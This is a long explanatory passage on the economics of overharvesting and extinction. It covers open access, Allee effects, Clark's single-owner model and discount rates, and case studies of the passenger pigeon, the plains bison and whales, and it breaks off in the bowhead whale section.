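The theory at first lacked evidence for its main assumption, that people value rarity. *Fatal attraction*, a follow-up study from 2009, called this assumption the missing "keystone" of the argument. *Rare Species Are Valued Big Time*, from the same year, concluded that people do value rarity. This makes the effect more plausible, but it does not show that people would pay for an expedition to kill the last animals.

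Burgess and colleagues tested the idea with market prices. For each 1 per cent fall in the catch, the price rose on average by 0.3 per cent for caviar, 0.65 per cent for minke whales in the north-east Atlantic and 0.98 per cent for California abalone, a large sea snail. Only abalone came close to the 1 per cent that would be dangerous even without range contraction. After accounting for catch size, they found no significant link between price and abundance in these species or in bluefin tuna. Buyers seem to have paid more because less was on sale, with little or no premium for rarity itself.

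These were mostly ordinary commercial markets in luxury food. Trophy hunters and collectors may care much more about rarity and could behave differently, and nobody has good price records for black markets. The anthropogenic Allee effect is therefore a weak explanation for the extinction of a food fish, but a reasonable one to consider for species that people collect, such as orchids and stag beetles.

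Expected rarity can also raise the price. Suppose that ivory sells for 100 today and that dealers expect elephants to be gone in ten years, when a tusk will fetch 200. At 5 per cent interest, 200 in ten years is worth about 123 now. Dealers will pay up to that amount for ivory to store, the higher price will attract more poachers, and the elephants may disappear because dealers expected them to. If the dealers had expected the elephants to survive, the price would have stayed low and the elephants might have lived. *Elephants* (2000) shows that both outcomes can be consistent with rational expectations. It suggests that governments could rule out extinction by committing to tough anti-poaching measures if the herd becomes too small. If nobody would believe that commitment, a government could instead stockpile ivory and threaten to sell it.

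### Populations too small to recover

In the Gordon-Schaefer model, even two fish can rebuild the stock, but real animals may be too scattered to find mates or too few to avoid inbreeding. These problems, known as Allee effects, can create a minimum viable population, below which deaths exceed births and the population dies out even if all hunting stops.

If a species cannot recover below some threshold, harvesting needs to stay profitable only down to that threshold to cause extinction. Suppose the threshold for the fish in the example is 5,000. If the price rises fivefold, the open-access formula gives a stock of 4,000. Boats will still make money at 5,000 fish, so they will push the stock below the threshold, even though catching the last thousand would have lost money.

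Harvesting can also raise the threshold itself. Taylor and Weder use the growth equation

*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)(*N*/*M* − 1),

where *M* is the minimum viable population. Growth is negative whenever *N* is below *M*. With *r* = 0.2, *K* = 100,000 and *M* = 20,000, the equation gives the following results for hunters who take a fixed share of the population every year.

| Share taken each year | Population settles at | Population dies out if it starts below |
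| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 12% | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| 15% | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| More than 16% | No stable size | Any size |

A harvest of 15 per cent could continue for decades without any sign of trouble. But it would leave the population only 20,000 above the size at which it would start to die out, and a disease or a bad winter could remove that many. Without hunting, it would take a loss of 80,000 to doom the population. If hunters continued to take 15 per cent after such a winter, they and the weather would together have caused the extinction, as the hunters and farmers did in the earlier forest example.

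A road or a strip of farmland that divides the habitat can be as dangerous to a species as extra hunters. If each half supports 50,000 animals and its population still needs 20,000 to be viable, the largest share hunters can take without causing extinction falls from 16 per cent to 4.5 per cent.

In Taylor and Weder's model, hunters take a fixed share of the remaining animals because consumers always spend the same fraction of their income on the harvested good. The price therefore doubles when the catch halves (a price flexibility of 1), which exactly offsets the higher cost of hunting scarcer animals and gives hunters no reason to quit. Most of the estimates of price flexibility that Burgess and colleagues collected are far lower, so real hunters would usually cut back sooner than those in the model.

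It is hard to tell how many species have such thresholds. Hutchings and Reynolds found that few collapsed fish populations recovered quickly and that most had hardly changed up to 15 years later. Slow recovery is expected near a threshold, but they also list damaged habitat, changes in the other species present and genetic effects of fishing as possible reasons. *Marine food web perspective to fisheries‐induced evolution* names an Allee effect as one of several things that may have kept north-west Atlantic cod from rebuilding.

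### Fleets that leave too late

The open-access equilibrium is the level at which a fishery would eventually settle. The stock may fall much lower on the way there, because a fleet that grew while fish were plentiful does not disappear as soon as fishing becomes unprofitable.

Suppose that 400 boats start fishing the full stock of 100,000 in the original example, and that the fleet grows or shrinks by 5 per cent a year for every 1,000 that each boat makes or loses. The fleet reaches nearly 4,000 boats, two and a half times the equilibrium number, at about the time the stock falls to its equilibrium level of 20,000. Owners then begin to lose money, but they leave slowly, so the stock keeps falling to about 3,600 before it recovers. A species that could not recover from below 5,000 would go extinct, even though its equilibrium stock is well above that level.

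*The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use* (Johnston 2005) reports that the economist Peter Berck proved in 1979 that fish cannot go extinct in the standard model, which has no minimum viable population because a population always grows proportionally faster as it gets smaller. Overshoot can drive the fish extinct when combined with another factor, such as a minimum viable population or low catch flexibility.

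North Sea herring had a low catch flexibility. Bjørndal and Conrad studied the Norwegian boats that surrounded whole schools with nets between 1963 and 1977, and estimated that a 1 per cent fall in the stock cut a fleet's catch by only about 0.56 per cent. At that rate, after a 90 per cent decline, a fleet of constant size takes 2.8 times as large a share of the remaining fish. Many owners left after 1968, but the boats that stayed could still catch herring faster than the stock replaced them.

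At 1975 prices and costs, the open-access equilibrium stock would have been about 430,000 tonnes. In Bjørndal and Conrad's simulation, the stock fell below this level and kept falling. When they raised the price from 735 kroner a tonne in 1975 to 2,000 in 1978 and held costs constant, the simulated herring died out in 1983. Norway and the European Economic Community had closed the real fishery at the end of 1977, and by 1983 the stock had recovered to an estimated 600,000 tonnes. The simulated extinction depends on a price that Bjørndal and Conrad had to guess, but the stock falls below the equilibrium even at the prices fishers received.

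How fast owners leave depends largely on what else they can do. If a boat costs 2,000 a year, 1,200 of which pays for the boat itself, and nobody wants to buy a used one, staying in port saves the owner only 800 a year. He will keep fishing until the stock is down to 8,000. Hunters who can switch to other prey, or fishers whose boats suit several species, will stop much earlier.

Johnston argues that open access produces cycles more often than disasters, because boats often leave quickly enough when fish are scarce for the stock to recover, and then return. He cites records showing that cod catches off Norway's Lofoten Islands rose and fell repeatedly over almost a century. But the weather and the food supply can also make catches rise and fall, so these records support his model less strongly than he suggests. By contrast, *Dynamic patterns of overexploitation in fisheries* reports that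 in many of the fisheries it modelled, fishers increased their effort as the stock shrank and continued until they caught almost nothing.

### Rare animals caught with common ones

Fishers can wipe out a rare species without making money from it if they catch it while fishing profitably for another. Suppose that the 1,600 boats in the example also catch a second fish, which nobody wants, and that each boat takes the same 0.01 per cent of its stock. Together they remove 16 per cent a year. They will keep catching the second fish however rare it becomes, because sales of the common fish cover the cost of every trip. If the second fish can grow by at most 10 per cent a year, it will die out.

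Hunters in forests also shoot rare animals while looking for common ones. *Primates in peril*, a review of threats to monkeys, apes and lemurs in four countries, warns that such opportunistic killing can greatly reduce a population.

A rare species that dies out in this way fails the incentive test, but open access may still have caused its extinction. The most profitable fleet in the example has only 800 boats, which would remove 8 per cent of the second fish each year, and that fish could survive at a fifth of its natural abundance. Owners who cooperated to protect their profits would therefore also save the second fish, even if they did not care about it. The same fleet would still wipe out a species whose population could grow by only 5 per cent a year.

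### Subsidies that keep boats fishing

Johnston blames governments more than open access for the worst collapses, because he thinks fishers would often leave in time if governments did not pay them to stay. If a government pays half the cost of each boat in the example, *c* falls to 1,000 and the open-access stock falls from 20,000 to 10,000. The fleet grows from 1,600 boats to 1,800, yet the yearly catch drops from 3,200 fish to 1,800. The government spends 1.8 million a year, and the owners still make no profit.

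Johnston's best example is the California sardine. During the Second World War the federal government bought almost the whole catch at high prices, and in 1945 it ordered the industry to catch a third more. Catches began to plunge the next year, and the fishery had collapsed by 1952. The sardine still exists, although Johnston calls this an extinction. He admits that nobody can be sure how much difference the government's purchases made.

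Subsidies grew after coastal countries claimed the sea up to 200 nautical miles from shore, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Fishers had hoped these claims would protect them from foreign fleets, and governments did keep many foreigners out, but they then helped their own citizens build boats. The New England fleet that fished for cod, haddock and similar species doubled from 600 boats to 1,200 between 1976 and 1982. By 1988, loans backed by the United States government had financed about 80 per cent of the cost of 43 factory trawlers in the Alaska pollock fishery. Johnston argues that subsidies win political support because fishing towns depend on the industry and their representatives fight hard for it, while voters elsewhere hardly notice the cost.

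Johnston makes a good case that subsidies worsened these collapses, but he goes too far when he treats them as an alternative explanation to open access. Suppose a government paid the whole cost of every boat. Under open access, the fleet would grow without limit and the stock would fall towards zero. If the owners could limit the fleet, they would still keep 50,000 fish, because that stock supplies the largest catch that can be repeated every year. The subsidy threatens the fish only because each owner can expect others to catch any fish he leaves.

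## Would a single owner have spared the species?

Harvesting can drive a species to extinction, and remain profitable throughout, without any failure to cooperate. If a single owner who could exclude everyone else would also have killed the last animal, competition among harvesters does not explain the extinction.

The imagined owner must differ from the real harvesters only in having no rivals. He faces the same buyers, uses the same boats and discounts future income at the same rate. If he were also more patient, any difference in outcome could be due to his patience rather than the absence of competition.

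The harvesters' discount rate is hard to observe because open access makes patient people act impatiently. A fisher who leaves a fish in the sea will probably lose it to someone else, so he catches it now even if he would have waited a year to catch two. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016), in *Harvesting the Commons*, note that when users destroy a common by overgrazing, against their joint interest, each acts as though he discounted the future more heavily than he would if the group acted together. Hunters who rushed to kill the last animals might have waited if they had owned them.

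### A fish stock as an investment

In 1962 the economists James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded from a study of Pacific halibut that a private owner would never push a stock below its most productive size, however high his discount rate. Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, came to dispute this, as Munro and Sumaila describe in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (2015). In 1973 he argued in two papers, one in Science and one in the Journal of Political Economy, that an owner might harvest a stock to extinction. Clark wrote that an owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation", a passage quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007). *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* (Swanson, 1994) credits Clark with the framework for most later economic work on extinction.

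Clark treated a stock of animals as an asset. Suppose a herd is worth 1 million after the cost of catching it, and grows by 5 per cent a year. If the owner leaves it alone for a year, he gains 50,000. If he sells it and invests the money at 10 per cent, he gains 100,000. At constant prices, an owner who cares only about money will sell.

Usually he will sell only some of the animals, because the rest breed faster when they are less crowded. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, give the rule for how many to keep. For the fishery in the previous section, where *r* is 0.2, *K* is 100,000 and the open-access stock *N*₀ is 20,000, it simplifies to

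*r*(1 − 2*N*/*K*) + *r*(1 − *N*/*K*) × *N*₀/(*N* − *N*₀) = *δ*,

where *δ* is the discount rate. The left side is the yearly return on leaving one more fish in the sea. Its first term is the change in the stock's yearly growth. Its second term is the saving in catching costs, as a share of the profit on a fish, because fish are cheaper to catch when there are more of them. The owner fishes until this return equals what he could earn elsewhere.

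| Discount rate | Fish the owner keeps at the costs in the example | Fish he keeps if catching costs nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| 5% | 52,300 | 37,500 |
| 10% | 45,900 | 25,000 |
| 20% | 37,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 27,100 | 0 |

An owner with a discount rate of zero keeps 60,000 fish, the stock that earns the largest yearly profit. At a rate of 5 per cent, he makes more money by catching another 7,700 immediately. Those fish bring in about 5 million after costs, which earns 250,000 a year in interest, while his yearly profit from fishing falls by only about 120,000. Above a rate of about 6.7 per cent, he keeps less than the most productive stock of 50,000 fish, so Crutchfield and Zellner were wrong.

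At the costs in the example, a single owner keeps a stock larger than the open-access level of 20,000 at every discount rate. Scott argued in 1955 that an owner would fish down to that level only if they cared only about the current season. Competition therefore reduces the stock in this example, but the fish survive under both open access and single ownership.

If catching costs nothing, open access leaves no fish. A single owner with a discount rate of 5 per cent would have kept 37,500 fish, so competition explains the extinction at that rate. At 20 per cent or more, he would have caught them all too. These results also hold if each fish costs a fixed amount to catch, as long as that amount is below the price. Some schooling fish may come close to this fixed-cost case.

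### When it pays to kill the last animal

Extermination pays a single owner if his discount rate is far enough above the species' intrinsic growth rate, *r*, and he can make a profit on the last animals. According to Munro and Sumaila, a discount rate above *r* is enough if the cost of catching each animal does not depend on how many are left. Clark's more general condition is a discount rate above 2*r*.

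The factor of two arises because a spared animal gives its owner a return in two ways. It breeds, which adds at most *r* a year, and it makes the others cheaper to find. This saving is worth at most another *r* if costs rise more and more steeply as the stock shrinks but the price still covers the cost of catching the last animal. Under those conditions, no stock can match a return of more than 2*r* elsewhere. If the return elsewhere is between *r* and 2*r*, the result depends on how strongly costs respond to scarcity.

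Clark's example was the blue whale. Onofri and Nunes (2015), in *Microeconomic framework for the economics of whales*, put its maximum growth at perhaps 4 to 5 per cent a year, less than other investments can earn. By Clark's general condition, extermination would be more profitable if the owner could earn more than 8 to 10 per cent elsewhere. The result is sensitive to the growth rate, since a whale population that could grow by 10 per cent a year would be safe unless the owner could earn well over 10 per cent, and perhaps more than 20. It also holds only if the last whales would sell for enough to cover the cost of the voyage, which is much less certain for animals scattered across an ocean.

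Clark assumed that prices stay constant, which may make extermination look more profitable than it is. If the owner expects the price of a whale to rise by 6 per cent a year, he expects a herd growing by 5 per cent to gain about 11 per cent a year in value, so he will keep it rather than sell it for an investment that returns 10 per cent. A single owner of all whales would also be the only seller, and selling them all at once would lower the price, so he would spread out the killing. This would give the whales more time to breed, though it may only delay their extinction.

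### Costs that rise as the animals disappear

Other economists made extinction seem the natural outcome for any animal that breeds slowly enough. In a 1977 model, Vernon Smith assumed that if the number of fishers and the size of the stock both halved, the total catch would halve too. Each fisher would then catch as much as before, so fishing would always remain profitable for at least a few people.

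Sinn (1982) objected to Smith's model in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, arguing that the sea does not shrink as the fish population does. If half the fish are left, each fisher catches about half as many, so half as many fishers would catch about a quarter of the original total. The cost per fish therefore rises without limit as the stock disappears. Sinn showed that, with this one change to the model, a single owner would never exterminate even a species with very low growth. He allowed for exceptions, such as anchovies, which herd together, and species that need a minimum number of animals to survive.

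Sinn's argument is convincing for animals that stay spread out. It fits the example fishery, where the cost per fish passes the price at 20,000 fish. But it depends on how fishing works for each species, which can be determined only from data.

In *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007) calculated the stock size that would earn the most profit, after discounting, in four fisheries: bigeye and yellowfin tuna in the western and central Pacific, and tiger prawns and orange roughy off Australia. In all four, it was larger than the stock size that gives the largest sustainable catch, even for the slow-growing, long-lived orange roughy. Once stocks reached the most profitable size, boats could land the same catch, or slightly less, with 20 to 30 per cent less effort. They also found that "fishing profits become negative long before biomass is fully depleted".

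These results support the collective action explanation of overfishing. If a single owner would keep a stock above its most productive size, fishers who have driven it below that size have hurt themselves as a group. Grafton and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the world's fisheries are in this condition. But four fisheries cannot establish the stronger claim in the university's summary, that fishing a stock to extinction would never be profitable, especially since none involved a small schooling fish or a land animal.

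The two sides argued again in 2010. In *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) maintained that fears of extinction under private ownership are "not baseless". Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton replied in a comment on the paper that nobody can presume such an outcome. They argued that the most profitable stock may exceed the most productive one even when a species grows very slowly and the discount rate is much higher than its growth rate. In the example fishery, for instance, if boats were expensive enough to raise the open-access stock to 55,000, an owner would keep more than 55,000 fish at any discount rate, because he never reduces the stock below the open-access level.

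Both claims can be true, since extermination can sometimes pay even if it often does not. Part of the dispute was about a more precise condition. Let *α* be the percentage by which the total catch rises when the number of boats rises by 1 per cent. It is below 1 if boats get in one another's way. As before, *β* is the catch flexibility. Munro and Sumaila report Clark's result that extermination never pays if *α* + *β* is greater than 1. If the sum is 1 or less, extermination pays at some combinations of price, cost and discount rate.

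To see why, suppose the owner takes a tenth of the stock every year. If *α* + *β* is greater than 1, the cost per fish rises without limit as the stock shrinks. If the sum is exactly 1, the cost per fish stays the same. Smith assumed a sum of 1, and Sinn objected that it should be higher. Yet according to Munro and Sumaila, both of whom had worked with Clark, Grafton and colleagues' own estimates added up to exactly 1 for one of the four fisheries. Smith's assumption may therefore be less far-fetched than Sinn thought, though it is probably still unusual. With *β* at 0.56, the median that Burgess and colleagues found, *α* would have to be 0.44 or lower, which means that doubling the fleet would raise the catch by little more than a third.

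### Stocks that are already small

The owner of an overfished stock normally lets it recover. Clark, Clarke and Munro find that he should stop fishing completely until the stock reaches the size he wants to keep. In the example, the stock takes a little over seven years to grow from 20,000 fish to 52,300.

A single owner who takes over a fleet he cannot sell will resume fishing sooner than if he could sell it. As in the earlier case, keeping a boat in port saves him only 800 of its yearly cost of 2,000, so at a 5 per cent discount rate he reopens the fishery at about 43,800 fish. As the boats wear out, he lets the stock grow towards 52,300. Even without competitors, an owner can therefore have too many boats and, for a time, fewer fish than he wants in the long run.

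If a species has a minimum viable population, a single owner may not find it worth waiting for the stock to recover. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proved that extermination then pays at any discount rate, however low, if the stock is close enough to the minimum and catching some of the animals is still profitable after the stock falls below it. This is because a stock just above the minimum grows so slowly that large profits lie far in the future. The result holds even if the last animals would be impossibly expensive to catch.

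How close to the minimum a stock must be for extermination to pay depends on the discount rate. The fish population described earlier needs at least 20,000 members. If catching them costs nothing and each sells for 1,000, an owner with 20,012 fish can sell them all today for about 20 million. Or he can leave them alone for some 47 years and then catch about 10,400 a year for ever. At a 5 per cent discount rate the two plans are worth about the same, so extermination pays only if the stock is within a dozen fish of the minimum. At 10 per cent it pays below about 21,900 fish. Cropper is right that a low discount rate does not guarantee safety, but in this example extermination pays only over a tiny range of stock sizes unless the rate is fairly high.

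Cropper also considered the case in which a species has no minimum viable population and each extra fish caught in a year is worth less than the one before. An owner whose discount rate exceeds the species' growth rate will exterminate a small stock but may preserve a large one, because selling off a large stock quickly would mean selling many fish at low prices.

The test should therefore imagine an owner who held the stock before the competition began. Suppose that competing fishers reduce a stock from 100,000 fish to a few thousand, and a company then buys it and finds it profitable to catch the rest. If the test started with the purchase, we would conclude that competition was not to blame. But an owner who had held the stock from the beginning might never have let it fall so low, in which case competition did cause the extinction, even though a sole owner caught the last fish.

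### When open access does no harm

If few people use a resource, a single owner might make no difference. Dasgupta and colleagues model people who fish for their own use, each stopping when another fish is no longer worth the effort. If there are few enough people, everyone can take all they want without depleting the stock, and an agreement to limit the catch would gain them nothing.

The fish stock in the example can replace at most 5,000 fish a year. Suppose each villager wants 5 fish a year. Nine hundred villagers take 4,500, and a stock that starts out full settles at about 66,000. With 1,100 villagers, the catch rises to 5,500, which is more than the stock can replace, and the stock dies out after about 80 years. This is a tragedy of the commons if the villagers value the future enough.

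A growing population is only one way to cross this line. A drought that lowered *r* from 0.2 to 0.17 would cut the largest sustainable catch to 4,250, too little even for the 900 villagers. Better nets could also push the catch past the line by making a sixth fish worth each villager's effort. In all these cases the villagers may have followed the same habits for generations without harm, which would make the danger hard to recognize.

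The model assumes that each fish takes the same effort to catch however few remain, which leaves out the main protection that rare animals have. If the effort rose as fish became scarce, the 1,100 villagers would cut back before the species was gone. The model shows how competition can turn from harmless to ruinous, but it probably exaggerates how often competition ends in extinction. Dasgupta and colleagues also assume that the species' growth rate exceeds the discount rate. If it did not, they note, depletion would be in the group's collective interest too.

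The economist Scott Barrett argued in 2024 that open access could be better than ownership. In his model of fish that roam the whole ocean, countries earn more together if their boats may fish anywhere than if they divide up the sea. Banzhaf (2026), in *Are Open Access Fisheries Really Preferable?*, traces this result to the assumption that a fleet either fishes a stretch of water or does not. In the model, each country can vary its number of boats and how far they sail, but it cannot fish its own waters more intensively. If a fleet can fish the same waters repeatedly, the advantage of open access disappears. If boats fishing in the same place also reduce one another's catch, countries earn the most by dividing the sea.

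Dividing the sea among countries is different from giving it one owner. If ten countries each own a tenth of an ocean through which the fish move freely, a country that spares a fish keeps only about a tenth of the benefit, as each herder did on the shared pasture. A species could therefore die out in waters that all have owners, even though a single owner of the whole ocean would have spared it.

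Even if a single owner would have spared the species, a government should not necessarily hand it to one company. Banzhaf lists three exceptions to the rule that ownership is more efficient than open access. First, it may cost too much to keep others out, as it did on the open range of the American West before barbed wire. The test leaves out this cost because its imaginary owner has no fences or patrols to pay for. Second, guarding one place may drive intruders next door, as a burglar alarm does. Third, the owner may become a monopolist, who might preserve the animals but overcharge customers.

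### Whose interests count

The test includes only the harvesters' gains and losses. Munro and Sumaila give two reasons why a government might keep animals that an owner would kill. First, it would probably use a lower discount rate than a private business does, which makes a large difference over long periods. A loss of 1 million a century from now counts as about 7,600 today at 5 per cent, but as about 370,000 at 1 per cent. Second, a government could count existence value, which is what people would pay to know that a species survives. An owner has little reason to consider this value because he cannot easily charge people for it. Munro and Sumaila point out that existence value can limit the harvest in Clark's model even if the animals never become harder to catch.

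Businesses capture some of the value of living whales. Onofri and Nunes cite estimates that whale-watching brings in $2.1 billion a year, while hunters make about $13,000 in profit per minke whale and $85,000 per fin whale. An owner who could sell tickets might spare whales near the coast that he would otherwise kill. But people who never take a boat trip can enjoy the whales' survival without paying. Five conservation organizations spend about $25 million a year campaigning against whaling, which probably understates what the public would give, because many people who care leave the paying to others.

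In principle, those people could pay an owner to keep his whales, but they face the same collective action failure as the people who valued the bird on the hillside, and later generations can't make an offer.

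## Four cases tested: passenger pigeon, bison, whales and northern cod

The passenger pigeon, the plains bison, the great whales and the cod off Newfoundland are four of the best-known cases of overharvesting, but only the pigeon is extinct. Hunters reduced the bison to a remnant, whalers wiped out whales in some seas but not others, and Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 after the stock had collapsed. For these three, the tests can show whether competition caused the collapse, but something else must explain why it stopped short of extinction.

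### The passenger pigeon

Blockstein and Tordoff estimate in *Gone forever* that North America once held three to five billion passenger pigeons, about a quarter of its land birds. The last huge nesting colonies formed around 1880. The species had probably vanished from the wild by about 1900, and the last captive bird died in the Cincinnati zoo in 1914.

People had eaten passenger pigeons for centuries. The flocks flew so low and so thick that a person could kill some by waving a pole, yet Yeoman (2014) writes that subsistence hunting did not threaten the species. The threat came from the commercial trade that grew after the Civil War with the telegraph and the railway. Professional hunters learned by telegraph where the pigeons were nesting, travelled there by train, and sent the birds to the cities by rail. Stanford University's *Passenger Pigeon* reports that a single hunter shipped about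 three million birds east from Michigan in 1878.

Three million birds is only a thousandth of three billion. The harm that hunters did to breeding probably mattered more than the number of birds they shipped. They raided the colonies in the nesting season, and parents that fled left their eggs and chicks to die. Blockstein and Tordoff blame both this disturbance and the killing. If a fifth of the adults died each year from causes other than hunting, and hunters broke up every nesting, three billion birds would shrink to about 320 million in ten years and 35 million in twenty.

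Forest clearing probably made the passenger pigeon easier to exterminate, but it can't explain how fast the great flocks disappeared. Pigeons lived largely on acorns and beechnuts, which trees produce in bulk only in some years, so the flocks had to search a vast area for food. But farmers cleared the eastern forests over some two centuries, and the flocks disappeared in about two decades. Some biologists point to forest loss because they doubt that hunters could have finished off the species. They argue that the trade should have slackened as the colonies became fewer and harder to find.

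Passenger pigeons bred in large colonies, which can explain why their decline continued after the trade had faded. A book review from the Independent Institute, an American free-market research organisation, describes how the flocks became too small to sustain their way of life, which is an Allee effect. A large colony produces more chicks than the local predators can eat. If predators take 10,000 chicks and each pair raises one, a colony of a million pairs loses 1 per cent of its young, a colony of 20,000 pairs loses half, and a colony of 10,000 pairs loses them all.

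In 2017 Murray and colleagues analysed DNA from preserved passenger pigeons and found less genetic diversity than in living pigeon species, as The Scientist reports. They believe this left the species less able to survive human pressure. Low diversity can't have caused the extinction by itself, since the pigeons had numbered in the billions with the same genes. Other researchers think the population rose and fell naturally with the supply of nuts. If the railway hunters arrived during a natural low, they had fewer birds to kill. In either case the pigeon would probably have survived without the hunting, so harvesting passes the cause test.

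The incentive test is harder to apply because there is no record of what hunters earned per trip as the flocks shrank. Pigeon was cheap meat, so its price is unlikely to have risen enough to pay for a search for the last few birds. But hunting only had to stay profitable until the colonies were too small to breed successfully. It probably did, because the birds crowded together, and hunters who knew where the last big colony was could raid it as easily as any earlier one.

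Whether a single owner would have spared the passenger pigeons can't be settled without figures for how fast the birds multiplied and what they were worth. An owner probably would not have broken up every nesting, because he would have lost the next year's birds. But he might still have let the species die out, because the flocks devoured crops and woodland was often worth more to its owners as fields. A French soldier who explored the continent in the seventeenth century wrote that the bishop had excommunicated the pigeons more than once for the damage they did. The Independent Institute's reviewer doubts that the extinction was a tragedy of the commons.

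Lawmakers saw at least some of the danger, and Pennsylvania prohibited killing pigeons on their nesting grounds. But a contemporary account quoted by Stanford University describes hunters ignoring the law and killing nesting birds by the tens of thousands. Hunters standing in a colony of millions may have found it hard to believe in a shortage, because birds that gather in one place look plentiful there even when the rest of the country has none.

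### The plains bison

North America held 25 to 30 million bison in the sixteenth century, according to the estimates that Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, considers most reliable. Settlers removed the herds east of the Mississippi over more than a century by hunting for food and farming the land. Another 10 to 15 million on the Great Plains disappeared in little more than ten years after 1870. By the late 1880s, fewer than 100 wild bison remained in the Great Plains states.

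Taylor, an economist, attributes this sudden slaughter to three conditions combined. First, in 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany worked out how to turn bison hides into useful leather. Second, nobody owned the herds or limited the kill. Third, the price of a hide hardly changed, however many the hunters shipped. Before the new tanning process, hunters had sold mainly meat, which spoiled in warm weather, and robes, the thick coats of animals killed in midwinter. Afterwards they could profit from killing a bison anywhere and in any month.

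A hide brought the hunter a little under $3. A good crew of four could kill and skin 60 bison a day, which brought in about $4,500 over a month of 25 working days. The four men could have earned about $200 a month between them as cattle hands. Before the cost of ammunition and wagons, three bison a day would have matched those wages, so hunting could remain worthwhile long after the herds had thinned.

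Hunters kept coming because the price of hides held steady. Manufacturers used bison leather for boot soles and machine belts, but cattle leather served almost as well. Taylor puts world exports at about 33 million hides in 1880, so even the million or so bison hides that Americans exported in 1875 were only 3 or 4 per cent of the market. In a smaller market, that many hides would have lowered the price and driven many hunters out.

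But a steady price does not cover the extra cost of finding the last animals, so in Taylor's model, as in the Gordon-Schaefer model, hunters give up while some are still alive. The real trade ended in much the same way, with the last hides going east in 1884. Two years later, the Smithsonian's taxidermist, William Hornaday, needed two expeditions, four months and the help of professional hunters to collect a group of specimens. The bison therefore passes the incentive test only down to a remnant, because hunting the last animals for their hides did not pay.

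Nobody counted the bison killed, and American trade statistics did not list bison hides separately, so Taylor used subtraction to estimate how many were exported. He divided the value of all hide exports by the price of a hide to get the total number of hides exported. He then used cattle numbers and a model of how ranchers manage their herds to estimate how many cattle Americans slaughtered each year. He took all the hides exported in 1870 and 1886 to be from cattle, because the bison hide trade had not begun in 1870 and was over by 1886. Those exports equalled 1 per cent of the cattle slaughtered in 1870 and 1.7 per cent in 1886. Taylor assumed that the share rose in a straight line between those years and counted all exported hides above that line as bison hides.

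The result is almost six million bison hides between 1871 and 1883. Taylor estimates that hunters killed nearly nine million bison to supply this number, because they lost some animals and ruined many hides.

His method would count any unusual surge in cattle hides as bison hides, so he checked his results against European records. Between 1872 and 1879, when hunters were destroying the southern herd, the American share of raw hide imports into Britain and France rose by nearly 5 percentage points from a level close to zero. He found no similar surge in Canada, where nobody seems to have tanned bison hides commercially. The import figures imply that Britain and France alone received more than 3.5 million bison hides. The increase during the northern slaughter of the early 1880s was small and not statistically significant. Taylor calls his case "largely circumstantial", though two different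 sets of records support it.

Taylor's figures leave room for other causes of death. The export hunt's nine million kills fall one to six million short of the number of bison that disappeared, even before counting calves born in those years. He calculates that a herd of 7.5 million, half of what the plains could feed, could have replaced 750,000 animals a year. Such a herd could have survived the export hunt's average kill of about 690,000 a year over 13 years. The hunt did more harm than a kill of that size spread evenly across the plains, because hunters concentrated on one region after another. Colonel Richard Dodge, who collected shipping figures from a railway, estimated that they killed more than three million bison on the southern plains from 1872 to 1874. Still, unless the herds were smaller than Taylor believes, other hunting or drought must have killed many of the animals.

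Hunting by Native peoples probably accounts for part of the difference. In Canada, Native hunters and the Métis, people of mixed Native and European descent, supplied traders with robes and pemmican, a food made of dried meat, fat and fruit. By one estimate that Taylor cites, they may have killed over 300,000 bison a year for trade and their own use. The Canadian herd was gone by 1879, before the American hide hunters moved north. Bison could therefore disappear without European tanning, though tanning does explain why they disappeared so fast in the United States. The economist Dean Lueck suggests that Native groups once managed the herds as common property, until pressure from settlers and the army broke down their rules.

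Other writers blame the railways or the army. Trains reached Cheyenne in 1867 and Denver in 1870, before the slaughter. In the late 1870s they carried less than a quarter of the hides that arrived in New York. On the northern plains the railway and the hide hunters came at the same time, so the railway's effect there is harder to judge. Nobody has found an army order to exterminate the bison, and the reports of soldiers shooting them describe tens or hundreds at a time.

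There is better evidence that the government chose not to intervene. In 1874 Congress passed a bill that would have allowed only Native hunters to kill female bison on federal land, and President Grant let it lapse without his signature. His Secretary of the Interior, Columbus Delano, had written that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because it would make Native people depend on farming. This helps explain why the hunt remained open to everyone. The government was able to set hunting quotas, since it limited the killing of fur seals on Alaska's Pribilof Islands to 100,000 a year.

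A single owner would probably have kept a large herd. Taylor uses a growth rate for bison of 20 per cent a year, which is high for such a big animal. Under the previous section's rule for a single owner, one who could earn 10 per cent elsewhere would have kept at least 3.75 million bison on plains that could feed 15 million, and sold about 560,000 a year. Taylor also points to the ranchers who captured a few survivors and bred them. They probably saved the species, but they acted when bison had become rare and therefore valuable, so their example is weak evidence of what an owner would have done in 1870.

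The economist P. J. Hill, whose work the Independent Institute's reviewer cites, raises a more serious difficulty by arguing that the valuable resource on the plains was the grass. If grazing cattle on it earned more than grazing bison, someone who owned both the land and the herds might have removed the bison too, though more slowly and with less waste. Taylor had already questioned whether the slaughter was efficient, because much of the bison's range was too poor for the longhorn cattle of the time and hunters left most of the meat to rot. Hill's argument is strongest for good grazing land, so the bison probably passes the single-owner test, at least for the 1870s.

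The bison case easily passes the knowledge test. In August 1872, a report in the London Times predicted that hunters would need only a few years "to wipe the herds out of existence". The hunters could see this too, but a hunter who spared a bison left it for the next crew.

### Bowheads and the Antarctic whales

Bowhead whales are an Arctic species that can live for more than 200 years. Freymueller and Fordham (2026), in *Centuries-old logbooks reveal how bowhead whales are recovering from near-extinction*, report that the species is now recovering. The whales between eastern Greenland and the island of Spitsbergen fared worst. According to Allen and Keay (2006), in *Bowhead Whales in the Eastern Arctic, 1611–1911*, Dutch, German and British crews were already hunting them intensively in 1611, and by 1911 no significant permanent population remained.

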